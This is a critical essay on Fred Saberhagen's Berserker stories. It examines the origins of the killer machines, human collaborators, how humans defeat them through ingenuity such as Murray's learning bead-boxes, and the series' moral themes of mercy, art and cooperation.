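# Human resistance and moral themes in Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories

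## What are the berserkers, and what did Saberhagen say they stood for?

The Berserker series is a long run of science fiction stories and novels by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007) about a war between living beings and a fleet of ancient automated warships. Humans in the stories call the ships berserkers, after the warriors of Norse legend. A berserker has no crew, repairs itself and builds others like it. Before they died, its makers gave it one basic command, to destroy all life. It can talk, bargain and wait, but only to carry out that command.

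In *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), the first of the stories, a single berserker can reduce the surface of a colonised planet to dust and steam within two days. The machine in that story is a battered hulk almost as wide as New Jersey. Human gunners have blown holes in it the size of Manhattan, yet their tactics still call for three warships to attack at once. Some later berserkers are smaller. One in *Wings Out of Shadow* (1974) is about as big as a tall filing cabinet and walks through a captured ship on metal legs.

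### The Builders and their weapon

The berserkers are machines left over from a war between two alien species, the Builders and the Red Race. The Builders made them to exterminate the Red Race. The machines did so, then exterminated the Builders too, and have been killing their way across the galaxy ever since. The official series summary, Saberhagen's *The Berserker Saga*, puts their release fifty thousand years in the past.

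Saberhagen developed this history gradually. In 1963 he wrote only of "unknown interstellar empires" and of makers who built the machine as a "random factor" to release in enemy territory. He named neither side and didn't explain how the makers died. By the 1979 story *Some Events At the Templar Radiant*, the makers are called the Builders but are still unknown. In the novel *Berserker Kill* (1993), a few of them appear alive, in suspended animation.

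Saberhagen gave his plainest account of how the Builders lost control in a late interview with the science fiction writer Ken Rand, *Simply Fred Saberhagen* (1997), where he said they "couldn't turn it off, or they didn't know how to" when the time came. Reviewers have given different explanations. The Skulls in the Stars blog post *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017) says the weapons followed their programming to the letter and both sides died as a result, which would put the fault in the Builders' instructions. Kirkus Reviews' *Berserker's Star* (2003) says the Builders programmed the machines to kill the enemy species, which would mean that something later went wrong and the killing spread beyond the order.

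Saberhagen's remark to Rand leaves both possibilities open. In *Some Events At the Templar Radiant*, a scientist named Sabel, who has wired up the remains of a berserker in his laboratory, reasons that the living Builders must have had a safe way to approach their machines during testing. If Sabel is right, a safeguard once existed but did not save the Builders. He is guessing, though, and he badly wants such a safeguard to exist.

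The war continues because the berserkers can repair and reproduce themselves. In *The Berserker Story*, an essay for the magazine *Algol*, Saberhagen (1977) explained that the machines have secret automated bases where they mend and improve themselves and build new units. *Berserker Blue*, a Publishers Weekly review of one of the later novels, likewise describes machines that redesign themselves and so present ever greater challenges to the human colonies. This ability was also convenient for Saberhagen, who called the series "divergent", meaning that a victory in one story does not count in the next. His editor worried in 1965 that the story *Stone Place* had finished the berserkers off, but Saberhagen wrote that they came back "as briskly as dandelions".

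The machines' tactics are deliberately unpredictable. According to *Without a Thought*, men believed that a berserker drew its battle plans from the random decay of atoms in a block of some long-lived isotope buried inside it. An enemy could calculate and ambush a berserker that always made the best move, but no one can calculate a plan based on atomic decay, even in theory. Saberhagen presents the isotope only as something "men thought", and no one in the story verifies it, though *Wings Out of Shadow* confirms that berserker computers use randomising devices in combat. The randomness also makes berserkers behave very oddly. The first berserker passes up an attack that was certain to succeed, possibly just to stay unpredictable, and Saberhagen calls it "half genius, half idiot". Chance affects only its methods, since in the end it always tries to kill any living thing it meets.

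The sources are vague about whether a berserker is conscious. The 1963 story calls the machine's war on life "unconscious", but a few paragraphs later describes the machine as "in some electrical way conscious" of its own damage. The publisher's copy for the first collection, Saberhagen's *Berserker* (1967), describes self-aware computers more intelligent than any human, while the official summary calls them only "near sentient".

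### Goodlife and badlife

Berserkers aim to kill everything, but they spare useful living helpers for as long as those helpers serve them. The machines call these helpers "goodlife" and living beings who resist "badlife." The second story in the series, *Goodlife* (December 1963), introduced the idea of the human collaborator, and later stories often return to it.

In *Berserker's Prey* (1967), excerpted in JSS Literary Productions' *The Later Tales*, a landing party of machines rounds up the survivors of a farming settlement. One machine crushes a squash in its steel hand and announces that all life will go the same way, "save that which serves the cause of Death". It then slowly squeezes the settlement's leader to make him order the others to cooperate, but he refuses. Greenleaf, the collaborator in *Wings Out of Shadow*, has agreed to serve the berserkers and defends them. He argues that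 human governments and causes use people up and drop them, whereas a berserker gives a good servant a quick, clean death: "All they want is for us to die, not suffer." That may be accurate as far as it goes, since the machines show no taste for inflicting pain, but they do inflict it to get something, as they did with the settlement's leader.

Humans have adopted the berserkers' word "goodlife" as the name of a crime. In *Some Events At the Templar Radiant*, the code of the Templars, a military religious order, makes willing service to the berserkers punishable by death. The hero of *Wings Out of Shadow* knows the word but prudently doesn't say it when he faces Greenleaf.

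### The alien who tells the stories

The early stories had appeared separately, with different heroes on different planets. Saberhagen added a narrator, the Third Historian of the Carmpan, to make them into a book. The Carmpan are a peaceful species with slow, squarish bodies. They cannot use force against any enemy, but they help humanity in the war through prophecy and other indirect means. The Third Historian can reach into the minds of men and machines, past and present, and he has compiled the stories out of gratitude to the humans who defended his world.

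Saberhagen complained in 1977 that every magazine story had to explain the berserkers afresh for new readers, and that he then had to cut the repeated explanations when he gathered the stories into a book. A historian who speaks between the stories can set the scene once, and can also comment. Before *Stone Place*, in the text that Saberhagen's omnibus *Berserkers* (1998) reprints, the historian observes that under the pressure of the war some human minds grew "as terrible and implacable as the machines they fought against", while a rare few rose to greatness. In his preface to *Berserker's Prey*, he counts tenderness among life's weapons.

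These are the most openly moral sentences in the early stories, but there are two reasons to be cautious about relying on them. First, they apparently came two years after the story itself, since the copyright list of Saberhagen's *Of Berserkers, Swords & Vampires* (2009) gives 1965 for *Stone Place* and 1967 for its introduction. Second, the speaker, the Third Historian, is an alien who admits, of the minds he looks into, "I often perceive what I cannot understand". He insists that what he sees is true but doesn't promise that his conclusions are.

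Saberhagen returned to the narrator in the frame he wrote for *The Berserker Wars* (1981), which JSS Literary Productions also excerpts. In it, human archivists in a Carmpan library find the Third Historian's private files. One archivist has begun to wonder whether it was a coincidence that humans first met the peaceful Carmpan just as the war began.

### Publication

The first story, *Fortress Ship*, appeared in the January 1963 issue of the magazine *Worlds of If*. It became *Without a Thought* in the 1967 collection of eleven stories. The novels *Brother Assassin* and *Berserker's Planet* followed in 1969 and 1975, and *Berserker Man* and a second collection, *The Ultimate Enemy*, in 1979. Six other writers, including Larry Niven and Connie Willis, contributed to a shared volume, *Berserker Base*, in 1985. The last novel was *Rogue Berserker* in 2005, by which time Saberhagen had written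 or contributed to seventeen books in the series. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Saberhagen, Fred* rates the first several books as the strongest and finds that the later ones weakened the impact of the premise.

### Saberhagen's account of the idea

Saberhagen said he had neither a series nor a theme in mind when he invented the berserker. In the summer of 1962 he was writing a story about a working game-playing computer that a person could make from a board, some small boxes and coloured beads. He had set it in deep space for no special reason. Well into the writing, he noticed that he had not yet named or described the menace his hero was to destroy on the second-last page. He typed a paragraph about a vast, lifeless fortress, then went back to writing about the checkers game.

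Frederik Pohl, who edited *Worlds of If*, paid $50 for the story and dropped its title, *To Move and Win*. In his acceptance note, which Saberhagen kept and quoted, Pohl praised the berserker ship but was less enthusiastic about the rest. He then urged Saberhagen to write more, arguing that a connected series would do more for his reputation than the same number of separate stories.

Saberhagen told this story at least four times over twenty years with hardly a change. An author's favourite anecdote tends to become fixed with retelling, but Pohl's note dates from the time of the sale and fits Saberhagen's account well. It reads like an editor's reply to a game puzzle with a monster added.

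In *The Berserker Series*, a short introduction written in 1977, Saberhagen (1980) recalled staring with satisfaction and bewilderment at his typed description of the berserkers. It seemed to him "not so much an invention as a recognition". He thought the idea suited him because it had come up from his subconscious without any planning. He named Theodore Sturgeon's *There Is No Defense* (1948) as a probable forerunner. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* supports this, describing Sturgeon's alien ship as another doomsday machine that has outlived its war.

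### Demons, Frankenstein and the fear of machines

In *Speaking with Fred Saberhagan*, Darrell Schweitzer (1979) suggested that the berserkers dramatised runaway technology and asked whether Saberhagen had such fears. Saberhagen mostly disagreed with this reading. He did not think the berserkers really represented technology, though being technological perhaps made them seem more real than "living beings or demons or whatnot" would have. He added that four billion people need a lot of technology to survive. When Schweitzer asked whether the idea had been modern demons, Saberhagen replied, "Yeah, demons might be closer to the idea." He was mildly agreeing with a leading question, though he had just used the word himself.

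The fiction supports this better than the interview does. The first story calls the berserker an "infernal machine" and a legacy of ancient evil. In *Wings Out of Shadow*, published five years before the interview, a pilot in combat sees his enemy as a demon-priest in a pulpit, with malevolent eyes, trying to damn him.

Eighteen years later, Saberhagen admitted in Rand's interview that "off and on, I'm a technophobe". The interview also likens the berserkers to Frankenstein's monster, which turns on its maker. In context, the admission is lighter, and less of a reversal of what he had told Schweitzer, than it first appears. Rand, not Saberhagen, tied the technophobia to the origin of the berserkers, and the evidence that follows is comic: a computer that scrambled paragraphs, a modem that broke for three days, and a fire-fighting robot that wet Saberhagen's shoes at a convention. Saberhagen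 had also earned his living as an electronics technician, for the US Air Force and then at Motorola, and someone can grumble about a modem and still believe that the world needs its machines. The Frankenstein comparison goes back at least to 1981, when the cover of Saberhagen's *The berserker wars* advertised a "Frankenstein weapon".

The two comparisons differ on blame, since Frankenstein's monster is its maker's fault and a demon was there before its victim arrived. Both fit Saberhagen's premise because it involves two sets of people. For the Builders, the berserkers are a Frankenstein story, but it is over before the first page, and nearly all those responsible are dead. The humans had no part in making or activating the berserkers. They settled other planets and met something old that hated them, or behaved as if it did. Since almost every story takes place on the human side, "demons"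 better describes how the berserkers work in the stories, while the Frankenstein comparison better describes where they came from.

### Moral questions without a moral programme

Rand also asked Saberhagen whether he had a moral agenda, and he said no. He said his characters face moral questions and have thoughts about them, "and I suppose they may be my thoughts", but he did not set out to teach lessons. He wanted people to keep turning the pages. There is no reason to doubt him, given how the series began and why Pohl wanted more of it.

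Critics have found lessons in the stories anyway, though not the same ones. *Saberhagen, Fred 1930–*, a biographical entry, collects a range of their views. A Publishers Weekly reviewer called the books "violent cautionary tales". Frank Perley, reviewing *Berserker Fury* (1997), was glad to find no attempt at "deep thoughts". Tom Easton traced the appeal of the series to mixed feelings about machines that support people and also take their jobs, which is close to the reading Saberhagen rejected in 1979. Gerald Jonas, in the New York Times, took the berserkers as stand-ins for the darker side of human nature, which is closer to the demons.

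A deliberate warning about artificial intelligence is even harder to find in Saberhagen's comments. He used the phrase "automated war machines that no one can turn off" to describe a plot idea, though a reader today may well hear a warning in it. As late as 1997, while discussing computer games, he told Rand that a computer could not really generate a character that talks back and forth with a player. His berserkers had been holding such conversations since 1963, so he evidently did not regard them as a forecast.

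The pattern in the stories has a more practical source in how Saberhagen constructed them. He told Rand that the people and worlds could change completely from one story to the next, while the berserkers stayed basically the same. With the enemy held constant, the stories vary in who fights, who makes a deal, and what either choice does to the people who make it. The berserkers are also stronger than the people they attack. An adventure writer who wants his heroes to win cannot keep giving them bigger guns, so he has to keep finding things that living beings have and the machines lack. Over forty years Saberhagen found many of these, and a list of them is easy to read as a moral.

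## How do humans defeat machines stronger than themselves?

In *Without a Thought*, small boxes of coloured beads save the humans. One berserker faces two small ships, one of which carries only a man, Del Murray, and his aiyan, Newton. An aiyan is an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs. It can learn to push buttons until a control panel matches a drawing, but it cannot think abstractly. By the end of the story, Newton has played a board game against the berserker for most of two hours and steadily improved without understanding the game.

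### The mind weapon

The humans need to stop the berserker from leaping out of normal space towards the colonies of a nearby sun. It cannot leap while their two ships stay close to it, but they dare not attack until a third ship, *Gizmo*, arrives in about eight hours. The larger ship, *Foxglove*, has a crew of two and waits on one side of the machine. Murray is in the other ship, ninety miles from the machine on the opposite side, and force fields block his retreat.

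The berserker then turns a mind weapon on Murray. Its beam stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, and the victim doesn't notice. Under its influence, Murray thinks that Newton has tied him to his chair as a prank. He decides to distract the animal with its favourite toys, some boxes of beads, and then loses track of his plan. The berserker can use the beam for about two hours at a time and must then switch it off for about as long.

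Human crews already have a partial defence. As the beam takes hold, Murray switches off his computers and has Newton fasten Murray's hands into fetters. Newton then flies the ship through a long sequence of feints he has memorized, while *Foxglove* replies to messages that Murray never sent. To get free, Murray has to recite the Gettysburg Address, which is too long for anyone under the beam to finish. He gets as far as "Four score and seven" before his mind wanders back to the beads.

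These precautions get him through the first attack. When his mind clears, *Gizmo* is still almost four hours away. *Foxglove*'s second officer wants to strike at once, while Murray can think, but the commander refuses because two ships have no real chance.

### Checkers as a test for a working mind

The berserker now proposes a game, a simplified form of checkers with a smaller board and fewer pieces. It promises Murray, "If you play well enough, I will not kill you right away." The commander guesses that the berserker cannot tell from outside whether its beam is working, so it will use the game to check Murray's brain continuously while it raises the power and tries different settings. It will attack as soon as his play shows that his mind has gone.

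Skulls in the Stars describes this as basically a story about a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The comparison is loose, because here the machine is the examiner and it is testing whether anything on the ship can still plan. A working computer would pass as well as a person. Saberhagen set a stricter test in *Inhuman Error* (1974), also published as *What Do You Want Me to Do to Prove I'm Human Stop*, where a ship has to prove that it is human. A game that any sound computer could play would not help there, because berserkers have sound computers.

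Murray stalls by asking about the board and about who moves first. The berserker replies that it will move first in every game, "to simplify matters", so Murray has to prepare only the even-numbered moves. He analyses the whole game, draws a card for each position that Newton could face, and marks the best move with an arrow. Newton only has to find the right card and copy the move.

Then Murray and the commander on the other ship both see the flaw. A player who follows the cards always makes the same move in the same position, while a man makes mistakes, changes his strategy and improves as he plays. Playing perfectly from the first game would give Newton away as surely as playing badly.

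### How the boxes learn

Murray's solution uses a couple of hundred of Newton's boxes. Each has a diagram of one position on its lid, with an arrow in a different colour for every move open to Murray's side. Each box holds six beads of each colour. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and makes the move shown by the arrow of that colour. He leaves the bead out until the game is over. If his side has lost, he throws away every bead he used. Otherwise, he puts the beads back in their boxes.

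Suppose a box offers three moves, one of which always loses. It starts with eighteen beads, six of them for the losing move, so Newton has a 6 in 18 chance of drawing that move. Each time he does, he loses the game and throws one of those beads away. If he removes no beads for the other two moves, his chance of drawing the losing move changes as follows.

| Losses caused by the bad move | Bad beads left | Beads in the box | Chance of drawing the bad move |
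|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 33% |
| 1 | 5 | 17 | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 8% |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The box improves more and more slowly, because bad beads take longer to turn up as they become rarer. On average, Newton would have to open it about 35 times to remove all six bad beads, and the last one alone would take 13 of those openings.

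The rule also removes beads for good moves. If Newton makes a sound move early in a game and a blunder later, he loses the game and throws away both beads. Over many games this tends to correct itself, because he throws away a bead every time he draws a losing move, but loses one for a sound move only when another move loses the game. The boxes for the end of the game improve first, and then the earlier boxes lose fewer good beads. But Newton never puts a good bead back, so a box that figured in eighteen lost games would be empty, and Saberhagen doesn't explain what Newton would do then.

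Because a draw removes no beads, the boxes learn to avoid losing but never to prefer a win. The results in the story fit this well. Newton loses the first four games, eventually gets a draw, and then loses and draws more games until the match becomes an endless run of draws "between two perfect players". He never wins. Saberhagen mentions only seven losses, far too few to clear the bad moves out of a couple of hundred boxes, so either Newton loses many games that the story doesn't count or "perfect" is an exaggeration. But Newton doesn't need to play perfectly as long as the berserker can see him improving.

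Donald Michie, a British researcher, had already built such a learner. His machine, MENACE, was made from about 300 matchboxes of coloured beads and learned to play noughts and crosses. In its first tournament, 220 games over two days, Michie beat it easily at first, but after the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. He then tried to trap it with unsound moves. It learned to deal with those too, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. That makes Newton's progress during a single session seem less far-fetched. Michie's machine also gained beads when it won, so good moves that had been wrongly penalised could recover.

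Martin Gardner described MENACE in his *Scientific American* column in March 1962. For readers who didn't want to collect 300 matchboxes, he invented a smaller game that needs only 24. *Hexapawn* explains that each player has three pawns on a board of nine squares, and wins by getting one across or by leaving the opponent without a move. The column came out a few months before the summer when Saberhagen was writing his story, so he could have known of it or of Michie's machine, but the dates don't establish that he got the idea from either. Murray says that the basic idea is "a couple of centuries old".

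In *MENACE in fiction*, Scroggs (2018) praises the story for a machine learning algorithm that is "actually correctly explained". He adds that the berserker had to choose a simplified game because full checkers would need far too many boxes. Murray admits something similar at the end, when he says he is glad the berserker didn't want to play chess.

### Is it human unpredictability that wins?

*Without a Thought* gives little support to a common reading of the series, that the berserkers lose because living beings are inconsistent and machines cannot predict them. The berserker is itself random by design, and Newton's moves are unpredictable only because he draws beads without looking, a method Murray can set up in an hour or two with leftover trade goods.

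Newton fools the berserker because his boxes vary their moves and learn from defeat, as the commander expects a human player to do. If he had put every bead back after every game, he would have varied his moves but kept losing at the same rate, while with the cards he would have played well but never varied. The beam disrupts planning and prediction, but it has no effect on the boxes because they work without a mind, and Murray did all the planning before it came on. "He couldn't, but his toys could," Murray says when the commander asks how Newton learned the game.

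Ingenuity therefore explains more than unpredictability does, but it doesn't destroy the berserker by itself. When *Gizmo* arrives, five minutes late, it and *Foxglove* attack immediately. The berserker needs all its energy to meet them, so it switches off the beam. Murray's computers recover and aim his missiles, Newton frees Murray's right arm, and Murray fires. The boxes kept him alive and in position until three ships could attack together, which human crews had already learned was necessary. If *Gizmo* had not come, Murray would presumably have kept drawing at checkers until the berserker ended the game.

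*Wings Out of Shadow*, which Baen Books has put online, offers better evidence for unpredictability. In the story, conscious thought is much too slow for space combat, so both sides let computers fly their ships and add randomising devices. Humans have found that a pilot's subconscious works better than the best of these devices. They block the pilot's eyes and ears, suppress the waking mind with electrical pressure on the brain, and connect the subconscious to the ship. The pilot experiences the fight as a nightmare. Some theorists believe that parts of the subconscious work outside time, a theory that appals most physicists but is useful in battle.

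The method harms its pilots, who come back catatonic or hysterical. Even those who recover can never do the job again. Not everyone has the talent for it, either. Ian Malori, a historian who goes out untrained because no one else is left, believes he has fought well, but his commander tells him that his ship merely sparred with the berserker and that two other pilots had to rescue him. Saberhagen writes that the whole system "had bought a little extra time", as Murray's boxes also do.

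The victory in *Wings Out of Shadow* comes after the berserkers capture Malori's ship and plan to send its nine small fighters ahead of their own force, to draw the defensive fire of a ship full of evacuees. The fighters need controlling minds, and Malori has several hundred computer models of historical people, which he uses in research. Greenleaf, the human collaborator, wants docile ones. Malori offers him an amateur violinist who detests fighting, a man blind in one eye, a cavalryman who kept falling off his horse and a youth with tuberculosis. These descriptions are true, but he leaves out that the men were some of the best fighter pilots of the First World War, among them Albert Ball and Manfred von Richthofen. The nine fighters attack the berserkers, which outnumber them by almost two to one. One fighter returns, and the model of Richthofen on board reports that it thinks none of the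 enemy escaped.

Unpredictability contributes to this victory, since Malori had expected the models to randomise better than ordinary devices. The models also surprise an enemy that mistakes them for allies, and they have the aggression and determination of the men they copy. Those qualities are human, but no living person is flying any of the ships. Saberhagen placed the line "machines of great power may hand on good" above the story.

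### Squash and mantis shrimps

The human victory in *Berserker's Prey*, which Saberhagen later retitled *Pressure*, depends on a vegetable. After a raid on his farming settlement, a boy named Gilberto Klee is held with eight other captives on a human transport ship that a berserker brain now controls. One of them, Ensign Rom, has served on this kind of ship. He paces out the length of their prison and works out that the brain's circuits must lie flat between two sheets of plastic at the front of the room. The captives can reach it, but they don't even have a screwdriver.

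The berserkers want healthy prisoners for their experiments, but the prisoners are losing their teeth and sight because their food lacks something. The ship's brain orders Gil to grow vegetables, and he suggests squash. Its machines bring soil, seeds, lights and sprinklers, and fill the room with growing trays that almost touch the plastic wall. Gil insists on tending the vines himself. Rom takes him for a collaborator and asks whether he is really going to do what the berserker wants. "A guy has to keep himself alive," Gil answers, "before he can do anything else."

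For weeks Gil twists vines and pinches off blossoms, and no one suspects anything. While the fruits are still tiny, he guides them into the gaps between the wall and a girder. As they grow, they push the plastic until it cracks and breaks the circuits inside. The machine that guards the prisoners begins to jump about, announces that the ship is under attack, and falls on its face, although no other ships are near. The captives spend several hours widening the crack, using the edge of Gil's gardening platform as a lever, and then take over the ship.

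Gil learned how hard a growing squash can push from the settlement's leader, the Old Man, who used to grow one inside a machine and pile weights on it to show his pupils. "Can't take a sudden shock," he told them. The berserker machine that crushed a squash at the settlement did not know how hard the same plant could push over several weeks. Mystery File's *If Science Fiction*, a magazine review dated April 1968, accurately says that knowledge of agriculture helps captives take over a ship. This kind of strength does not depend on randomness, since Gil wins by knowing exactly what a squash will do.

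In the preface that JSS Literary Productions reprints, the Third Historian says that gentle and humble living things can show surprising strength. This describes the squash better than it describes Gil. Gil's last thoughts are of the Old Man, whom the machines killed slowly, and he says of the broken brain, "I hope it felt the whole thing."

Saberhagen used an animal in a similar way in *Smasher* (1978). According to Sunjian's *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker Short Story "Smasher"*, from a website about mantis shrimps, a berserker crashes on an ocean world and releases dozens of plate-sized machines, which hunt two married couples. A shark swallows one of the machines, which cuts its way out. But when nearly three dozen of them cross a shallow pond, large mantis shrimps break their ceramic armour to pieces. The shrimps are looking for soft meat and don't know they are in a war.

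### A formula

These stories repeat a formula, but it is not quite that a berserker loses because it fails to understand people. In *Berserker's Prey*, the machine needs to understand only plants, and in *Smasher* it meets an animal it was not prepared for. Knowledge of people does matter in *Wings Out of Shadow*, but there a human, Greenleaf, lacks it, and the machine simply approves his plan.

A more exact pattern is that the berserkers supply the means of their own defeat. They propose the checkers match and fix the order of play in advance, which reduces the work Murray has to do. They carry in the soil and build the trays against the wall. They have the nine fighters launched for their own use. This solves a problem for Saberhagen, whose heroes have few weapons or none, but each time a berserker overlooks something, the next one is a little less frightening. Saberhagen could avoid this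 by making the enemy cleverer. In the novel *Shiva in Steel* (1998), one berserker computer suddenly develops tactics its human opponents have never seen before, so inventiveness isn't limited to living things.

The machines also remain threatening because of the damage they do before humans defeat them. Murray's berserker has destroyed a colonised planet before he meets it. Malori is escaping from a world where everything humans made is gone, and Gil has seen nothing to give him hope that anyone else on his planet is alive.

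## Do mercy, art and cooperation count as strengths in the stories?

A Carmpan could not have fired Murray's missiles, and the whole species depends on allies who can fight. According to Saberhagen's series summary, humans were the only starfaring race to bring "the heritage and instinct of battle" into space. Skulls in the Stars calls this ironic, since the trait a peaceful neighbour would most fear in humans is the one that keeps that neighbour alive.

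The Builders and the Red Race shared an instinct for war that killed them both and left the berserkers behind. The cover copy of Saberhagen's *Berserker Death*, an omnibus of three novels, calls those two species "war-maddened" and describes humans as "an equally relentless opponent" for the machines. This is only sales copy, but it raises an awkward problem for the series. If humans win simply by being relentless, it is hard to say why anyone should prefer them to the berserkers, beyond the fact that humans are alive.

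### An alliance of rivals

*Stone Place* (1965) begins as humanity gathers a fleet. Johann Karlsen, the young High Commander of Sol's defence, is coming down to Earth in a shuttle with a thousand volunteers, but so many people have come to cheer him that he can't land. One of the volunteers is Mitchell Spain, a Martian who has signed up for the battle bounty and hopes the money will give him time to write.

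These allies barely tolerate one another. A tall man from newly independent Venus calls Spain an outlander, and the two stare each other down before the shuttle has landed. Karlsen's half-brother, Felipe Nogara, heads his own empire, and Spain assumes he is scheming for economic power over yet another planet. When Karlsen waves politely to the roaring crowd, Spain decides that his modesty must be an act.

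A Carmpan ambassador then flies up in an open car, connected by wires and fibres to the animals and equipment around him. Some characters think the Carmpan look like machines. The ambassador is a Prophet of Probability, part mystic and part mathematician, and he sees in Karlsen "life greater than any strength of metal", a power that will resonate in everyone else and bring victory. Loudspeakers carry this to the crowd. When the alien's expression changes, an Earthman on the shuttle has the sound cut, so only the people on board hear him say that death and failure will follow victory, and that "he who wins everything" will die owning nothing.

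Karlsen lets his men repeat the prophecy but asks them to add that he has no faith in prophecies that are not of God. According to Saberhagen, everyone in the shuttle knows that the Carmpan are right nine times out of ten.

In this scene cooperation is almost a weapon in itself. The prophet credits Karlsen with an effect on other people rather than with skill or firepower. The alliance includes a man who came for the money, planets that dislike each other, and a species that contributes foresight, so it doesn't depend on good motives, but it does need a leader all of them will follow. Unlike whoever was working the loudspeakers, Karlsen gives his men a reason to trust him when he lets them repeat the bad half of the prophecy.

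The fleet wins, and victory is also supposed to bring Karlsen a bride, whom Spain privately describes as "of famed beauty". Skulls in the Stars complains that the women in the first collection are largely passive and exist for men to fight over and win, and Spain thinks of this bride as part of the prize.

### The man who hunted Leviathan

The Third Historian blames the war's "steady deforming pressure" for making some human minds as implacable as the machines. Twenty years after *Stone Place*, Saberhagen wrote a novel about a man with such a mind.

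*Berserker Blue Death* (Saberhagen, 1985) opens as Niles Domingo, the mayor of a colony called Shubra, is about to walk his daughter Maymyo up the aisle. An attack alarm goes off, and a huge blue berserker known as Leviathan destroys the colony and kills her. She was the last of his family, as his wife and two other children had died in a ship crash about ten years earlier.

Domingo makes his choice in an early chapter, which Baen Books has put online. Four days after the attack, some of the surviving Shubrans have set aside their grief and taken their ships out to help guard the twenty or so colonies left in the nebula. Gennadius, the military base commander and Domingo's old friend, wants him to do the same. Domingo calculates that guarding a colony would give him at most one chance in twenty of meeting Leviathan, and refuses.

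Domingo's arithmetic is reasonable. If Leviathan is equally likely to attack any of twenty colonies next, a ship stationed at one of them has a one in twenty chance of being there when it attacks. But that is also the chance that the people there will need the ship, and Domingo leaves them out of the calculation. He still thinks clearly, but all his thinking now serves a single purpose, as a berserker's serves its basic command.

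He spends his nights aboard his own ship, watching a recording of the attack over and over as if it were an engineering problem. He is building a model of the nebula to predict Leviathan's next move. When Polly, one of his crew, says she is worried about him, he replies, "There's not enough left of me to worry about." Elsewhere on the base, his fellow citizens are deciding without him, though he is their mayor, whether to rebuild Shubra or never go near it again.

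Domingo and Gennadius finally argue in front of a roomful of nervous new colonists. Gennadius has been telling the colonists that berserkers are machines, like the video recorder in the room, not demonic monsters, and that people can learn to manage them. Domingo says that "machine" is an inadequate word and that he wants Gennadius there when he pulls out Leviathan's heart. Gennadius answers that revenge on a piece of metal is crazy. Domingo asks whether his daughter's body was a machine too, then tells his friend, "I can see that you're a machine."

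Gennadius is saner than Domingo, even if Saberhagen thought demons a fair comparison. Domingo confuses machines and people. He has started to call Leviathan "he" and to treat it as someone he can punish, and he looks at a friend as if the friend were equipment.

Publishers Weekly names *Moby Dick* and the western *The Searchers* as Saberhagen's models for Domingo's story. Like Captain Ahab, Domingo loses a leg to the thing he is hunting, but unlike Ahab he succeeds. In the reviewer's view, Domingo is so fanatical that he ends up as Leviathan's "inhuman acolyte", with his whole life built around it.

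Saberhagen lets Domingo's revenge succeed, and presumably some of the colonies in the nebula are safer for it. In the story, then, a person can beat a berserker by becoming like one. But Domingo loses everything else he might have cared about, including the survivors who came to him for help in finding somewhere to live.

### Traitor or victim?

Domingo starts out kindly and moves towards the machines, whereas the central figure of *Goodlife* (December 1963) begins on their side. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, which calls him only Goodlife, a berserker has kept him alive since he was a small child and taught him to hate humans. When two captives, a man and a woman, come aboard, he is drawn to them. The story also has a puzzle, since a character called Hemphill must work out how to blow up the berserker, but the reviewer thinks the story's power lies in its emotion.

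The Templars' code makes willing service to the machines a crime, which fits Greenleaf, who had lived among humans before he chose the machines. Goodlife has had no chance to compare the two. The berserker gave him his hatred much as the Builders gave the berserker its command, and it is hard to see what he could have betrayed.

That makes Goodlife a victim, but he is still dangerous, because a man who serves the machine out of ignorance can get prisoners killed as surely as one who serves it on principle. Saberhagen's Third Historian promises to record the thoughts of "your heroes and your traitors", and Goodlife doesn't fit neatly into either group. He also differs from the berserker, which can never have any goal except death. Although he has learned only to hate humans, he is attracted to the first two he gets to know.

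### The painter, the girl and the Titian

In *Patron of the Arts*, a story from August 1965 available online from Baen Books, Piers Herron is a famous painter who is tired of life and despises people even before he meets a berserker. He is leaving Earth on the *Frans Hals*, a travelling museum carrying the planet's art treasures to what the authorities believe is safety. A berserker catches the ship within hours. While the two crewmen die fighting the machines that have boarded, Herron sets up his easel. One machine stops to stare at him, and he begins to paint the deadliness he feels in its gaze.

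Herron tells the machine that Earth, without its art, holds only "a swarm of animals, breeding and dying, fighting". An obituary of Saberhagen in The Independent describes a similar idea in the series, that life is a virus and the berserkers are antibodies acting for an invaded universe. Herron is close to believing this when the machine asks him what is good. He tells it to answer the question itself, and it says that serving death and destroying life are good. Herron replies that it is almost right about life, but he can't see what there is to praise in death. When it insists that it is entirely right, he hesitates for a long time and then says no.

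To show the machine where it is wrong, Herron pulls out Titian's portrait *Man with a Glove*. The machine asks whether this is an attempt to say that life is good. Then it examines Herron's own canvas and asks, "An attempt to praise me?" Herron breaks his brush. The machine's questions are rather good criticism, even though it had just described the Titian as the image of a "life-unit" with a negligible third dimension.

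Before the capture, the ship's captain, Hanus, had shown Herron a one-person lifeboat and asked whether he could trust Herron. Herron now decides to put the Titian in it, as perhaps the one worthwhile thing he can still do. On the way to the stern he hears a feeble pounding from a crate of statuary. Inside is Hanus's lover, a terrified girl whom Hanus had been smuggling off Earth. Hanus had meant the lifeboat for her. Herron tells her to hold the door while he brings the painting through.

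Then he stops and looks at the portrait for a long time. All he can see is that the fingertips of the man's bare hand, unlike the girl's, "were not bitten bloody". He puts her in the boat, tells her which button to press, and shuts the hatch.

Herron's mercy is cold. He thinks the girl plain and wonders what Hanus saw in her, and Saberhagen never names her. He acts because he notices a pair of hands, not out of any general love of humanity. The Titian helps, since he notices the hands by looking at it, but he has to give up the painting to act on what he has seen.

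When the machine comes back, Herron asks it to save his portrait of it after destroying the other pictures. The machine asks why he thinks it would destroy paintings. It explains that even when paintings try to praise life, they are dead things in themselves, and therefore good. The Titian was never in danger, so Herron had not given it up by leaving it behind.

The machine has meanwhile repaired the *Frans Hals* and set its course. It tells Herron that his mind is divided but that the greater part of it has praised death, and it releases him so that other people can learn from him to do the same. Art does save a life here, but the art is Herron's own ugly canvas rather than the Titian masterpiece, which the machine understood but was unmoved by.

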